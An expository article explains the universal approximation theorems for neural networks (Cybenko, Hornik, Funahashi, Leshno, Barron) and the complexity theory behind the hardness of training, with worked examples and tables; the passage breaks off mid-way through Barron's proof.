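# Universal approximation theorems for neural networks, and why finding the weights can be computationally hard

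## What is a neural network, and what makes a problem computationally hard?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many copies of one simple unit. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. Training a network means adjusting the coefficients in those sums, called weights, until the network's outputs match a set of examples. From 1989 on, George Cybenko, Kurt Hornik and others used mathematical analysis to prove that, with enough units in a single layer, some choice of weights brings the network as close as desired to any function in a very wide class. These results, called universal approximation theorems, establish that suitable weights exist, but computing them is a separate problem. Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require, have shown that for several versions of this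 problem no fast method works in every case, provided certain widely believed conjectures hold.

### Networks of simple units

The plainest network of interest has one hidden layer, a row of units between the input and the output. For an input x, which is a list of d numbers, it computes

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ s(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), with j running from 1 to N.

Unit j multiplies each input number by a separate coefficient and adds up the products to get wⱼ·x. It then adds a constant bⱼ, the bias, and applies the activation function s. The output f(x) is the sum of the N results, each scaled by a number aⱼ. The network's weights are all its adjustable numbers, including the biases, so this formula has N(d + 2) of them. Even for a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels and a hundred hidden units, it has 78,600 weights. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026) uses a version with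 one more weight, a constant added to the output.

The architecture of a network is how many units it has, which layers they are in, and how they are connected, all of which is set before anyone chooses the weights. Width is the number of units in a layer, here N, and depth is the number of layers.

Three activation functions matter most in the theory. A threshold unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches a set value and 0 otherwise. The sigmoid, s(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), is a smooth version of that step, and Halverson points out that it approaches a sharp step as the weights inside it grow. The ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, t), replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Some nonlinearity is essential because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. With the activation function s(t) = t, a network of any size would reduce to ordinary linear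 regression.

Exclusive or (XOR) is the standard small example of what a hidden layer adds. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No single threshold unit can compute it. Suppose one could, with coefficients w₁ and w₂ and threshold t. The input (0, 0) must give 0, so t is greater than 0. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) must give 1, so w₁ and w₂ are each at least t. Then w₁ + w₂ is at least 2t, which is greater than t, so the unit outputs 1 on (1, 1), where XOR is 0.

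Two hidden threshold units and a threshold output unit are enough to compute the XOR of two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂. The first hidden unit, h₁, is 1 when x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.5, and the second, h₂, is 1 when x₁ + x₂ is at least 1.5. The output is 1 when h₁ − h₂ is at least 0.5.

| x₁, x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
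| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first hidden unit outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, the second outputs 1 when both are, and the output unit subtracts the second from the first. ReLUs can compute the same function with different weights, since max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the same four inputs.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved related limits. For example, a machine with one layer of intermediate units cannot compute parity, the many-input version of XOR, unless at least one of those units receives every input. Minsky and Papert suspected that adding a layer of threshold units would help little, although Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of such units can compute any logical function.

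### Four questions about the weights

Four questions about a neural network are easy to confuse: whether suitable weights exist, how many weights the task requires, how much data is needed to identify them, and how much computation is needed to find them.

All four questions have easy answers for XOR. Suitable weights exist, because the table lists them. The minimum number of hidden units in this layout is two. The four rows of the table are enough data to identify XOR, but the first three are not, because they also fit plain "or", which gives 1 on the input (1, 1). A person can find the weights with a little thought, and a computer could find them by trial and error, but trial and error scales badly. The XOR network has nine weights, counting the threshold of the output unit, so trying ten values for each means testing a billion combinations. The same procedure would mean 10 to the power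 78,600 combinations for the image network above.

On larger tasks the answers differ. Cybenko's theorem establishes that good weights exist, but Halverson warns students that it doesn't give the number of units needed for a required accuracy or guarantee that gradient descent will find those weights. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Even when the data determine an answer, computing it may be impractical. A long enough encrypted message usually determines its key, because only one key turns it into readable text, but a good cipher prevents anyone from computing that key in a reasonable time. Similarly, a set of examples can determine a network's behaviour while its weights remain impractical to find.

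### Polynomial time, NP and reductions

Complexity theorists judge how hard a problem is by how fast an algorithm can solve it. They count the algorithm's elementary steps and look at how the count grows with the length n of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the count stays below some fixed power of n. The class P consists of the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time.

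The line between polynomial and exponential time is only a rough guide to which algorithms are fast. On an input of size n, an algorithm that takes n^1000 steps counts as fast and one that takes 1.0000001^n steps counts as slow, even though the second would finish sooner at any practical size. Aaronson (2016) replies in the survey *P ?= NP* that such algorithms are rare, and that most of the problems people care about in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, have algorithms with small exponents. The definition is also convenient because a polynomial-time algorithm that calls another one a polynomial number of times still runs in polynomial time, and because it does not depend on the make of the computer.

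The Clay Mathematics Institute's page *P vs NP* gives an everyday example. Four hundred students apply for a hundred dormitory places, and the dean supplies a list of pairs who may not both get a place. Checking a proposed group of a hundred students is easy, because it contains only 4,950 pairs to look up on the list. Finding an acceptable group is harder, because there are about 10^96 ways to choose a hundred students from four hundred, more than the number of atoms in the known universe.

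NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can verify in polynomial time. In the dormitory problem, the question is whether an acceptable group exists, and the group itself is the proof. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer can find the answer in polynomial time without being given a proof. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are equal. Most computer scientists believe they differ, but nobody has proved it. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a December 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics and expected no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

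Without a proof, theorists compare problems using reductions, which are efficient translations of one problem into another. The dormitory problem can be translated into the problem of finding a "clique", a group of people who are all friends with each other. Fortnow's post gives the example of finding a clique of 300 people on Facebook. To translate the dormitory problem, we draw a network of the four hundred applicants and call two of them friends unless the dean's list names them as a pair. This takes checking 79,800 pairs, which a computer does almost instantly. An acceptable group of a hundred students is then exactly a clique of a hundred friends, so a fast method for finding cliques would also solve the dormitory problem fast.

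Translating the dormitory problem into the clique problem shows that the clique problem is at least as hard as the dormitory problem, not the reverse. So to show that a new problem is hard, one translates a problem already believed to be hard into the new one.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. If it is also in NP, it is NP-complete. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin found the first natural examples in the early 1970s. The best known is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical formula satisfies all of its conditions, where each condition is an "or" of at most three variables or their negations. Richard Karp showed in 1972 that the clique problem is NP-complete. The translation above also works in reverse, so the dormitory problem is NP-complete too. A polynomial-time algorithm for even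 one NP-complete problem would prove that P = NP.

These statements concern a whole family of inputs, so they depend on which quantities can grow. The dormitory problem is NP-complete when the number of applicants and the number of places both vary. If the number of places is fixed at a hundred and only the number of applicants, n, grows, trying every group takes roughly n^100 steps, which is polynomial but far too many to run in practice. Hardness results for neural networks also depend on whether the number of inputs, the width and the number of examples are each fixed or allowed to grow.

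Hardness results also differ in what they assume. NP-hardness rules out polynomial-time algorithms if P ≠ NP. Some results make a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999, under which 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c greater than 0. OpenAI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026 with a faster algorithm. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the algorithm is still nowhere near polynomial time and doesn't help with some other NP-complete problems, such as the travelling salesman problem. NP-hardness results still hold. Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis have lost their support, though they may still be true.

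### Hard in the worst case

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves an NP-hard problem correctly on every input, though many inputs may still be easy. If the dean's list is empty, any hundred students will do. If no student appears on it more than once, the clerk can cross out one name from each pair and choose any hundred of the remaining students.

SAT, the general form of 3-SAT, shows how wide this gap can be in practice. In *On P, NP, and Computational Complexity*, Vardi (2010) reported that industrial solvers of the time routinely handled formulas with over a million variables, while some formulas with a few hundred variables were beyond every existing solver. He added that no good theory explained why the industrial cases were so tractable. Aaronson accepts that heuristics often do well but warns against relying on this, because cryptography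 depends on problems for which heuristics fail, and because people's experience is biased by how seldom they attempt searches they already consider hopeless. Ciphers need a stronger kind of hardness than NP-hardness, since typical, randomly chosen inputs must be difficult, and P ≠ NP is not known to imply that any such problem exists.

Aaronson lists a neural network with millions of weights, along with jigsaw puzzles and airline schedules, as a case where there are astronomically many possibilities but any one of them is quick to check. Fortnow points out that P ≠ NP could be true in a world where neural networks "work just fine on the problems we actually care about".

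### Fitting examples and learning from them

The input to the training problem is an architecture and a list of labelled examples, and the task is to find weights whose total error on those examples is as small as possible, or below a given bound. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the network's output and the label, summed over the examples. The older literature often treats a yes-or-no version called the loading problem, which is to decide whether any weights fit all the examples exactly.

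Training fits a network to examples so that it will do well on new cases. In 1984, Leslie Valiant formalized this goal as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. An algorithm receives random examples labelled by an unknown function from a known class, and with high probability it must produce a predictor that is nearly always right on new examples from the same source. It learns efficiently if its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and in the required accuracy and confidence.

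In proper learning, the predictor must belong to a prescribed class, such as the networks of one given architecture. Improper learning allows any predictor that a computer can evaluate quickly, and this freedom can make a hard problem easy. *Proper vs Improper Learning* (Chan, 2019) gives the example of rules that join three "and" conditions by "or". Any such rule can be rewritten as a longer list of three-part "or" conditions that must all hold, which is easy to learn. The algorithm starts with every possible condition and deletes those that some positive example violates. Pathak's *Computational Complexity of Binary Classification* credits Leonard Pitt and Valiant with the result that no efficient algorithm can learn these rules if it must output a rule in the original form, unless RP = NP, which would mean that algorithms making random choices could solve every NP problem in polynomial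 time.

A lemma in *Lecture 5* (Juba and Lu, 2015) connects proper learning to exact fitting. Suppose we draw examples at random from a list of m and give them to a proper PAC learner, requiring an error below 1/m. A predictor that is wrong on any of the m examples has an error of at least 1/m, so one that meets the requirement must fit them all. An efficient proper learner would therefore solve the fitting problem with high probability, so where fitting is NP-hard, proper learning is hard too unless RP = NP. The argument does not cover improper learning, because a predictor from outside the class can fit every example without showing that any member of the class does.

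## What did Cybenko and Hornik prove?

A staircase of threshold units is enough to approximate a function of one variable. Take a function g on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope is at most M in absolute value, and an allowed error ε. Sutherland (2025), in *Universal Approximation*, divides the interval into steps of width ε/M and puts one threshold unit at the start of each step. Across each step, the network outputs the value of g at the start of that step. Since g changes by at most M × ε/M = ε over one step, the error never exceeds ε. The network uses M/ε units, rounded up.

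Once a threshold unit switches on, it stays on for all larger x, so its output weight only needs to add the change in g since the previous threshold. If the thresholds are b₀ = 0, b₁, b₂ and so on, the first output weight is g(0) and each later one is g(bᵢ) − g(bᵢ₋₁).

If g(x) = x² and ε = 0.1, the slope 2x is at most 2, so the network has 20 units with thresholds 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95. The first unit has output weight 0. For i from 1 to 19, the unit with threshold i/20 has output weight i²/400 − (i − 1)²/400 = (2i − 1)/400.

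| Unit i | Threshold | Output weight | Network's output from here to the next threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.0075 | 0.0100 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.0125 | 0.0225 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.0475 | 0.2500 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.0925 | 0.9025 |

At x = 0.52 the network outputs 0.25, while the true value is 0.2704. The largest error is 0.0975, at x = 1. Equal steps waste units where the function is nearly flat, and Sutherland notes that a new unit is necessary only after g has changed by more than ε. For x², nine units are enough, each with an output weight of 0.1, with thresholds at the square roots of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9.

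The same design works with smooth units. If s is the sigmoid, s(400(x − bᵢ)) is so steep that it differs noticeably from a threshold unit only very close to bᵢ, where the output changes smoothly from one stair to the next instead of jumping. The error for x² stays below 0.1.

The staircase is not enough with two or more inputs. A threshold unit with two inputs is on over a whole half-plane, everywhere on one side of a straight line. To raise the output only over one small square, the network has to detect where several half-planes overlap. A second hidden layer can do that easily, but a single hidden layer can only add half-planes together. Whether one hidden layer was enough for any number of inputs remained an open question until the late 1980s.

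In 1957 Andrey Kolmogorov proved that sums and compositions of functions of one variable can represent every continuous function of several variables exactly, with a fixed number of terms. But these one-variable functions depend on the target function, whereas a neural network uses the same activation function for every target. The 1989 theorems keep the activation function fixed but allow a small error.

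### Cybenko's theorem

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, calls a function s sigmoidal if s(t) tends to 1 as t goes to plus infinity and to 0 as t goes to minus infinity. It need not increase steadily in between. He proved that if s is continuous and sigmoidal, then for any continuous function g on the d-dimensional cube [0, 1]^d and any ε > 0, some network f of the one-hidden-layer form given earlier, with s as its activation function, satisfies |f(x) − g(x)| < ε at every point x of the cube. Mathematicians say that these networks are dense in the continuous functions on the cube, much as the fractions are dense in the real numbers.

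Cybenko argues by contradiction, without constructing a network. A three-dimensional example illustrates the idea. A plane through the origin leaves out most of space, and an arrow perpendicular to the plane has a dot product of zero with every point on the plane, but not with every point in space.

The continuous functions on the cube form a vector space with infinitely many dimensions. The functions that networks compute form a subspace of it, because the sum of two networks is a larger network and a multiple of a network is a network. Suppose that networks could not approximate some continuous function as closely as we like. By the Hahn–Banach theorem, there would then be a continuous linear rule L that assigns 0 to every network but not to every continuous function. This rule is the counterpart of an arrow perpendicular to a plane. By the Riesz representation theorem, every such rule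 is an integral, L(h) = ∫ h(x) dμ(x), where μ is a finite signed measure, which spreads positive and negative mass over the cube.

Each single unit is itself a small network, so this μ would satisfy

∫ s(w·x + b) dμ(x) = 0 for every w and b,

without being zero itself. Cybenko calls s discriminatory if no nonzero measure can satisfy this equation. For a discriminatory activation function the supposition fails, and the networks are dense. It remains to show that sigmoidal functions are discriminatory.

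Fix w and b and consider the units s(λ(w·x + b) + c) as λ grows. Where w·x + b is positive, they tend to 1. Where it is negative, they tend to 0. On the boundary, where it is exactly zero, they always equal s(c). The units are all bounded by the same constant, so the integral of the limit is the limit of the integrals, which is zero. This gives

μ(half-space) + s(c) μ(boundary) = 0 for every c.

Letting c go to minus infinity makes s(c) vanish, so the half-space has total mass zero, and then so does its boundary.

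If all the mass were positive, the proof would end there. But positive and negative mass could cancel in every half-space, so the argument needs one more step. A slab between two parallel planes is the difference of two half-spaces, so its total mass is also zero. Every staircase function of w·x therefore has integral zero. On a bounded range, staircases uniformly approximate sine and cosine, as they do x², so the integrals of sin(w·x) and cos(w·x) are zero too. Together, these integrals for all w make up the Fourier transform of μ. A measure whose Fourier transform is zero everywhere is itself zero, which contradicts the choice of μ.

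The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) points out that shifting and rescaling extend the theorem from the cube to any compact (closed and bounded) set.

Wang (2025), in *A Note on Cybenko's Universal Approximation Theorem*, reports a mistake in Cybenko's proof that might not be easy to fix along the same lines. At least one sentence of the original is wrong as printed, because it treats finite sums of interval steps as dense among all bounded measurable functions. A function that flips between 1 and −1 infinitely often as x approaches 0 is a counterexample, since any finite sum of steps is constant just to the right of 0 and so differs from the function by at least 1 somewhere. The argument needs only sine and cosine, which are continuous and don't have this problem. The theorem also has several independent proofs. *Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid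 Function* (2025) adds a constructive one that the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL has checked line by line, and gives as a motive that proofs on paper can leave subtle assumptions implicit.

### Sorting points into regions

Cybenko's theorem covers only continuous target functions, but a function that assigns inputs to classes jumps at the border between two classes. He therefore proved a second result for classification. If the cube is divided into finitely many numbered, measurable regions and g(x) is the number of the region containing x, then for any ε > 0 there is a network that stays within ε of g except on a set of volume at most ε.

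The proof uses Lusin's theorem, a standard result in analysis, which says that a measurable function agrees with some continuous function outside a set of volume at most ε. The first theorem then gives a network close to that continuous function. Some exception is unavoidable because a continuous network must take intermediate values between classes.

This result limits the volume of the misclassified points but not their location. For a single closed region D, Cybenko also gives a version that restricts where errors can occur. The network approximates, to within ½, a continuous function that equals 1 on D, falls steadily with distance from D, and reaches 0 at distance ε. A point is classified as inside D when the network's output is at least ½. This correctly classifies every point of D and every point at least ε away from it, so errors can occur only in the thin shell between them. For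 a disc of radius 0.3 in the unit square and ε = 0.01, that shell covers less than 2 per cent of the square.

### Squashing functions and products of units

Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved that networks with one hidden layer can uniformly approximate every continuous function on every compact set as closely as desired. The theorem holds for any number of inputs and every squashing function. A squashing function tends to 0 on the left and 1 on the right and, unlike some of Cybenko's sigmoidal functions, never decreases. It can have jumps, so the theorem covers threshold units.

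They start from the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which concerns a collection of continuous functions on a compact set. Suppose the collection contains all sums, constant multiples and products of its functions. Suppose also that for any two different points, some function in the collection takes different values there, and that at every point some function is not zero. Then for every continuous function on the set, some function in the collection approximates it uniformly, to any desired accuracy.

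Ordinary networks do not meet the condition on products, because the product of two sigmoid units is generally not a sum of sigmoid units. Hornik and colleagues therefore began with networks that can multiply the outputs of units before adding them up. With any continuous, nonconstant activation function, these product networks meet all the conditions, so they are universal approximators.

The next task is to get rid of the products. Hornik and colleagues take the cosine as the activation function and use the identity

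cos a · cos b = ½ cos(a + b) + ½ cos(a − b).

(Their paper prints the identity without the ½ and with a wrong sign, but these errors don't affect the argument.) Applying the identity repeatedly turns any product of cosines into a sum, so sums of terms of the form a cos(w·x + b) can approximate every continuous function. Each term is a function of one variable, a weighted sum of the inputs, so a staircase of squashing units can approximate it.

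For example, cos x₁ · cos x₂ equals ½ cos(x₁ + x₂) + ½ cos(x₁ − x₂). On the unit square, the sum x₁ + x₂ runs from 0 to 2 and the difference x₁ − x₂ from −1 to 1. The slope of a cosine is never more than 1 in size, so twenty steps of width 0.1 approximate each cosine to within 0.1. Forty threshold units in a single hidden layer, none of which has to detect a small square, therefore approximate the product with an error of at most 0.1.

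Both proofs depend on Fourier analysis, though they look very different. Hornik and colleagues use sums of cosines explicitly, and Cybenko remarks that his argument uses them implicitly when he takes the Fourier transform.

### What "any measurable function" means

Hornik and colleagues also claim a more general result than Cybenko's first theorem. Their abstract states that networks can approximate "any Borel measurable function" to any desired degree of accuracy. The Borel measurable functions are the smallest class that contains the continuous functions and the limit of every sequence of its members that converges at each point. The class includes functions with jumps and much less regular ones, and Hornik and colleagues say it contains virtually all functions relevant in applications.

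For these functions, however, "accuracy" has a weaker meaning. Hornik and colleagues fix a probability measure μ, which describes how often each input occurs, and define the distance between two functions as

ρ(f, g) = inf {ε > 0 : μ{x : |f(x) − g(x)| > ε} < ε}.

"Inf" means the greatest lower bound. Two functions are close in this sense if they differ noticeably only on a set of small probability, where they may differ by any amount.

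A network of continuous units computes a continuous function, so it cannot approximate a function with a jump arbitrarily closely at every point, however many units it has. For example, let g be 0 up to x = ½ and 1 beyond it. A continuous function within 0.49 of g everywhere would be at most 0.49 just to the left of ½ and at least 0.51 just to the right, so it would have a jump, which is a contradiction. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, uses an example of this kind, which every continuous function misses by at least ½ somewhere.

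A threshold unit can reproduce this jump exactly, but threshold networks have the same limitation when there are two inputs. Let g be 1 on a disc and 0 outside it. Finitely many threshold units cut the plane into pieces with straight edges, and the network is constant inside each piece. Some piece must contain points both inside and outside the disc, and the error is at least ½ at one of them.

Besides uniform distance and distance in measure, there is the mean difference, which averages the error over all inputs. The table gives all three distances for pairs of functions on [0, 1], with every input equally likely. The ramps begin at ½ and rise in a straight line from 0 to 1.

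| Pair of functions | Largest difference | Mean difference | Distance in measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at ½, ramp of width 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.091 |
| Jump at ½, ramp of width 0.01 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0099 |
| Zero, spike of height 1,000 and width 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 |

As the ramp gets steeper, the mean difference and the distance in measure shrink towards zero, while the largest difference stays the same. The spike shows how the first two differ, because a rare but enormous error affects the mean difference but barely changes the distance in measure. A small uniform error guarantees a small error in the other two senses, but not the other way round. Hornik recommends uniform distance when a network has to do well on all inputs in a region, and the mean difference when average performance matters. Cybenko's theorem for sigmoidal functions with jumps uses the mean difference.

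Hornik and colleagues restate their result in a form that is easier to use. For every measurable function g and every ε > 0, some network stays within ε of g on a compact set of probability at least 1 − ε. The user can choose the compact set when the target is continuous, but when the target is only measurable, the set depends on the target and the user cannot decide which inputs it leaves out. For example, if one input in a million is an emergency, a network can be within a ten-thousandth of the target in this metric and still be wrong in every emergency.

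### Which activation functions work?

Journals received Ken-ichi Funahashi's proof in May 1988, Hornik and colleagues' in September, and Cybenko's in October. Funahashi (1989), in *On the Approximate Realization of Continuous Mappings by Neural Networks*, proved uniform approximation on compact sets for every activation function that is continuous, bounded, increasing and not constant. He started from a formula by Bunpei Irie and Sei Miyake that expresses a function as an integral over infinitely many units. The formula requires an activation function with finite area under it, which a sigmoid does not have, so Funahashi subtracted one shifted sigmoid from another to get a bump with finite area. He then cut the integral off at a finite range and replaced it with a finite sum in which each term is a pair of sigmoid units.

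Funahashi also explained why approximation is the most one can expect. A network of logistic sigmoids is infinitely smooth, and a power series describes it near every point, so the network can approximate a function with a corner, such as |x|, but never equal it.

In 1991, Hornik dropped most of the remaining conditions. Using Cybenko's method, he proved that every bounded, nonconstant function is discriminatory, whether or not it is sigmoidal. Networks with such units can approximate, in the mean, any function whose own mean size is finite. (His first theorem is printed with "unbounded" where the abstract and the proof have "bounded".) If the activation function is also continuous, they can uniformly approximate continuous functions on compact sets. If it is smooth as well, one network can approximate a smooth function and its derivatives at the same time, which Hornik notes is useful for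 learning smooth movements in robotics. He concluded that universal approximation comes from the layered architecture and not from a particular activation function, but warned that activation functions would not all perform equally well in practice.

Hornik's theorem does not directly cover ReLUs, because they are unbounded, but it can be extended to ReLU networks. Berzal (2026) observes in *The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* that the difference of two shifted ReLUs is bounded. The function max(0, t) − max(0, t − 1) is 0 for negative t, rises linearly to 1 at t = 1, and stays there. This is a squashing function, so any network that uses it can be rewritten as a ReLU network with twice as many units.

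Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) proved in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* that networks with one hidden layer can uniformly approximate every continuous function on every compact set, to any accuracy, if and only if the activation function is not a polynomial. The theorem applies to activation functions that are bounded on every bounded interval and whose points of discontinuity, together with the limits of those points, have total length zero. A function that differs from a polynomial only on a set of length zero counts as a polynomial.

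A network with one hidden layer and a polynomial activation function cannot approximate every continuous function, however wide it is. If the activation s is a polynomial of degree k, then s(w·x + b) is a polynomial in the inputs of degree at most k, and adding up such units never raises the degree. With s(t) = t² and one input, for example, every such network computes a quadratic, and every quadratic differs from x³ by at least ¼ somewhere on the interval from −1 to 1. Sutherland notes that deep, narrow networks escape this restriction. Feeding one polynomial into another multiplies their degrees, so adding layers can raise the degree.

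For the converse, suppose first that s has derivatives of every order and that there is one input x. The expression

[s((w + h)x + b) − s(wx + b)] / h

is a network with two units. As h shrinks, it tends to the derivative with respect to w, which is x s′(wx + b). At w = 0 this is x times the constant s′(b). Taking k derivatives in the same way gives x^k times s⁽ᵏ⁾(b), where s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th derivative. Since s is not a polynomial, for every k there is some b at which this constant is not zero. Dividing by it shows that networks come as close as desired to every power of x, and hence to every polynomial. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials come uniformly close to every continuous function on a closed interval, which completes the argument.

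The method can be very economical with units. With the logistic sigmoid, b = 1 and h = 0.1, a symmetric version for k = 2 gives the network

f(x) = −1100.6 s(1 + 0.1x) + 2201.2 s(1) − 1100.6 s(1 − 0.1x).

These three units stay within 0.0012 of x² on [0, 1], where the twenty-step staircase was off by up to 0.0975.

If s is not smooth, Leshno and colleagues average it over small shifts, which produces a smooth function that sums of shifted units can approximate. The derivative argument applies to any such average that is not a polynomial, and if all of the averages are polynomials, then so is s. To extend the result from one input to many, they use the known fact that sums of functions of single weighted sums, g₁(w₁·x) + g₂(w₂·x) + ⋯, are dense in the continuous functions. By the one-input result, sums of units can approximate each term.

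The bias also matters. Without it, sine would fail as an activation function, even though it is continuous, bounded and not a polynomial. Every unit sin(wx) is 0 at x = 0, so every sum of these units is also 0 there and cannot approximate cosine, which is 1 at that point. Adding a bias fixes this, since sin(x + π/2) = cos x.

### Conditions that popular versions drop

These theorems hold only under several conditions, which popular accounts often omit when they say that a neural network can compute any function. Sutherland's lecture notes quote the slogan "Neural networks can do anything!!" and add that the same is just as true of decision trees, though people say it less often. Weierstrass had already proved that polynomials are universal approximators in this sense.

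The theorems guarantee uniform approximation only on a compact region fixed in advance, and they don't constrain the network's output outside it. The staircase for x² outputs 0.9025 for every input above 0.95, including x = 10, where x² is 100. More sigmoid or threshold units would not fix this, because any finite number of them has a bounded output while x² grows without limit. The region must be closed as well as bounded. For example, 1/x is continuous on the interval from 0 to 1 with 0 removed, but it grows without limit near 0, so no finite network of bounded units can approximate it uniformly there. The result for measurable functions can do without a fixed region only because any probability distribution on the inputs puts nearly all its probability on some bounded set.

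The width is also unlimited. The number of units needed depends on the target function and the allowed error, and no single width works for every continuous function. Cybenko states his result for networks with "no constraints" on the number of units or the size of the weights.

Finally, the weights are exact real numbers and the units compute without rounding. The three-unit network for x² multiplies tiny differences between sigmoid values by more than a thousand, so if each unit's output is rounded to four decimal places, the network returns about 1.10 at x = 1 instead of 1. Leshno and colleagues mention a more extreme case, a continuous activation function with which a single hidden unit can approximate every continuous function of one variable on any interval as closely as desired. Such an activation function can contain near-copies of all the continuous functions on an interval, laid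 end to end along the number line. The unit's weights select the right stretch, so their digits hold all the information about the target function.

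## How large does the network have to be?

Cybenko's and Hornik's theorems put no limit on the number of units. With one input, the staircase needs only M/ε of them. With d inputs, the obvious extension is to cut the cube [0, 1]^d into small cells and store one value for each. Suppose the target changes by at most 0.1 when every input changes by at most 0.1, and an error of 0.1 is acceptable. Cells of side 0.1 are then small enough, so the network needs 10^d of them: a hundred for two inputs, ten billion for ten, and 10^784 for a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels. Sutherland describes a ReLU network with two hidden layers that works this way, and adds that the exponential growth is not just an artefact of the proof. The growth affects any network design that must approximate every continuous function.

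### The curse of dimensionality

This exponential growth with the number of inputs, d, is the "curse of dimensionality". It is less severe for smoother functions. In 1989 Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli studied the functions on the cube whose partial derivatives up to order r are all at most 1 in size. They proved that if a method describes each of these functions by a list of numbers that depend continuously on the function, it needs at least c ε^(−d/r) numbers to achieve an error of ε, where c does not depend on ε. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (2016), by Dmitry Yarotsky, applies this bound to the weights of a network. *The Representation Power of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that Hrushikesh Mhaskar had already proved a matching upper bound, using networks with a single hidden layer.

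The table gives ε^(−d/r) for an error of ε = 0.01. It omits the constant, which depends on d and r, so it shows how the size grows rather than the exact number of weights.

| Derivatives r | d = 2 | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10^20 | 10^200 |
| 2 | 100 | 10^10 | 10^100 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 100 | 10^20 |

The exponent d/r comes from a counting argument. The cube can be divided into K^d cells of side 1/K, with a small smooth bump in each cell pointing either up or down. Bumps this narrow can have a height h of only about K^(−r), because otherwise their r-th derivatives would be too large. Choosing up or down in each cell gives 2^(K^d) different functions. Any two of them differ by 2h at the middle of some cell, so no network can approximate both with an error less than h. Approximating all of them that closely therefore takes 2^(K^d) different networks, so the weights must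 carry at least K^d bits of information. Setting h equal to ε makes this about ε^(−d/r) bits.

That argument bounds the number of bits, but a single weight with enough digits could hold them all. The continuity condition rules this out. Let the height of each bump be any number between −h and h, with at least one bump at h or −h. These functions form the surface of a box with K^d dimensions. If a network has fewer than K^d weights and they vary continuously with the target, the Borsuk–Ulam theorem from topology implies that some function f and its opposite −f receive the same weights. Since f and −f are 2h apart, the network's error on at least one of them is h or more.

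Requiring the weights to depend continuously on the target is a real restriction, since Yarotsky notes that the best weights generally do not, even in shallow networks. *Maximally Spread Out Measures and Implications for Phase Transitions in Approximation Theory* (2026) instead limits the size of the weights. It considers ReLU networks whose weights grow only moderately and whose depth grows very slowly with the number of weights. For functions with r derivatives, these networks achieve the exponent d/r, and no other family of comparable complexity does better.

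### Barron's theorem

In 1993 Andrew Barron found a large class of functions for which the error falls at a rate that does not depend on the number of inputs. Membership depends on how the function breaks up into waves. Suppose f is a sum of terms c cos(w·x + θ), each with an amplitude c, a frequency vector w and a phase θ. Barron's constant C_f is the sum of |c| |w| over all the terms, so fast waves count for more. For cos x₁ · cos x₂, which is a sum of two waves with amplitude ½ and frequency length √2, C_f is √2. For a general function the sum becomes an integral,

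C_f = ∫ |w| |f̃(w)| dw,

where f̃ is the Fourier transform of f.

Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, state the theorem for a ball of radius R and any probability distribution of inputs inside it. For every n, some network with one hidden layer of n + 1 sigmoidal units has a mean squared error of at most

4R² C_f² / n.

If R = 1 and C_f = 10, the network needs about 40,000 units to reach a typical error of 0.1 (a mean squared error of 0.01), whether it has two inputs or a hundred.

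The proof first builds a network that may have billions of threshold units, and then samples from it. As in the proof by Hornik and colleagues, a staircase of threshold units approximates each wave. The slope of the wave is at most |c| |w| and the ball is 2R across, so the sizes of the output weights in that staircase add up to at most 2R|c| |w|. The sum of all the staircases equals f, up to a constant and a negligible error, and its output weights have a total size A of at most 2R C_f.

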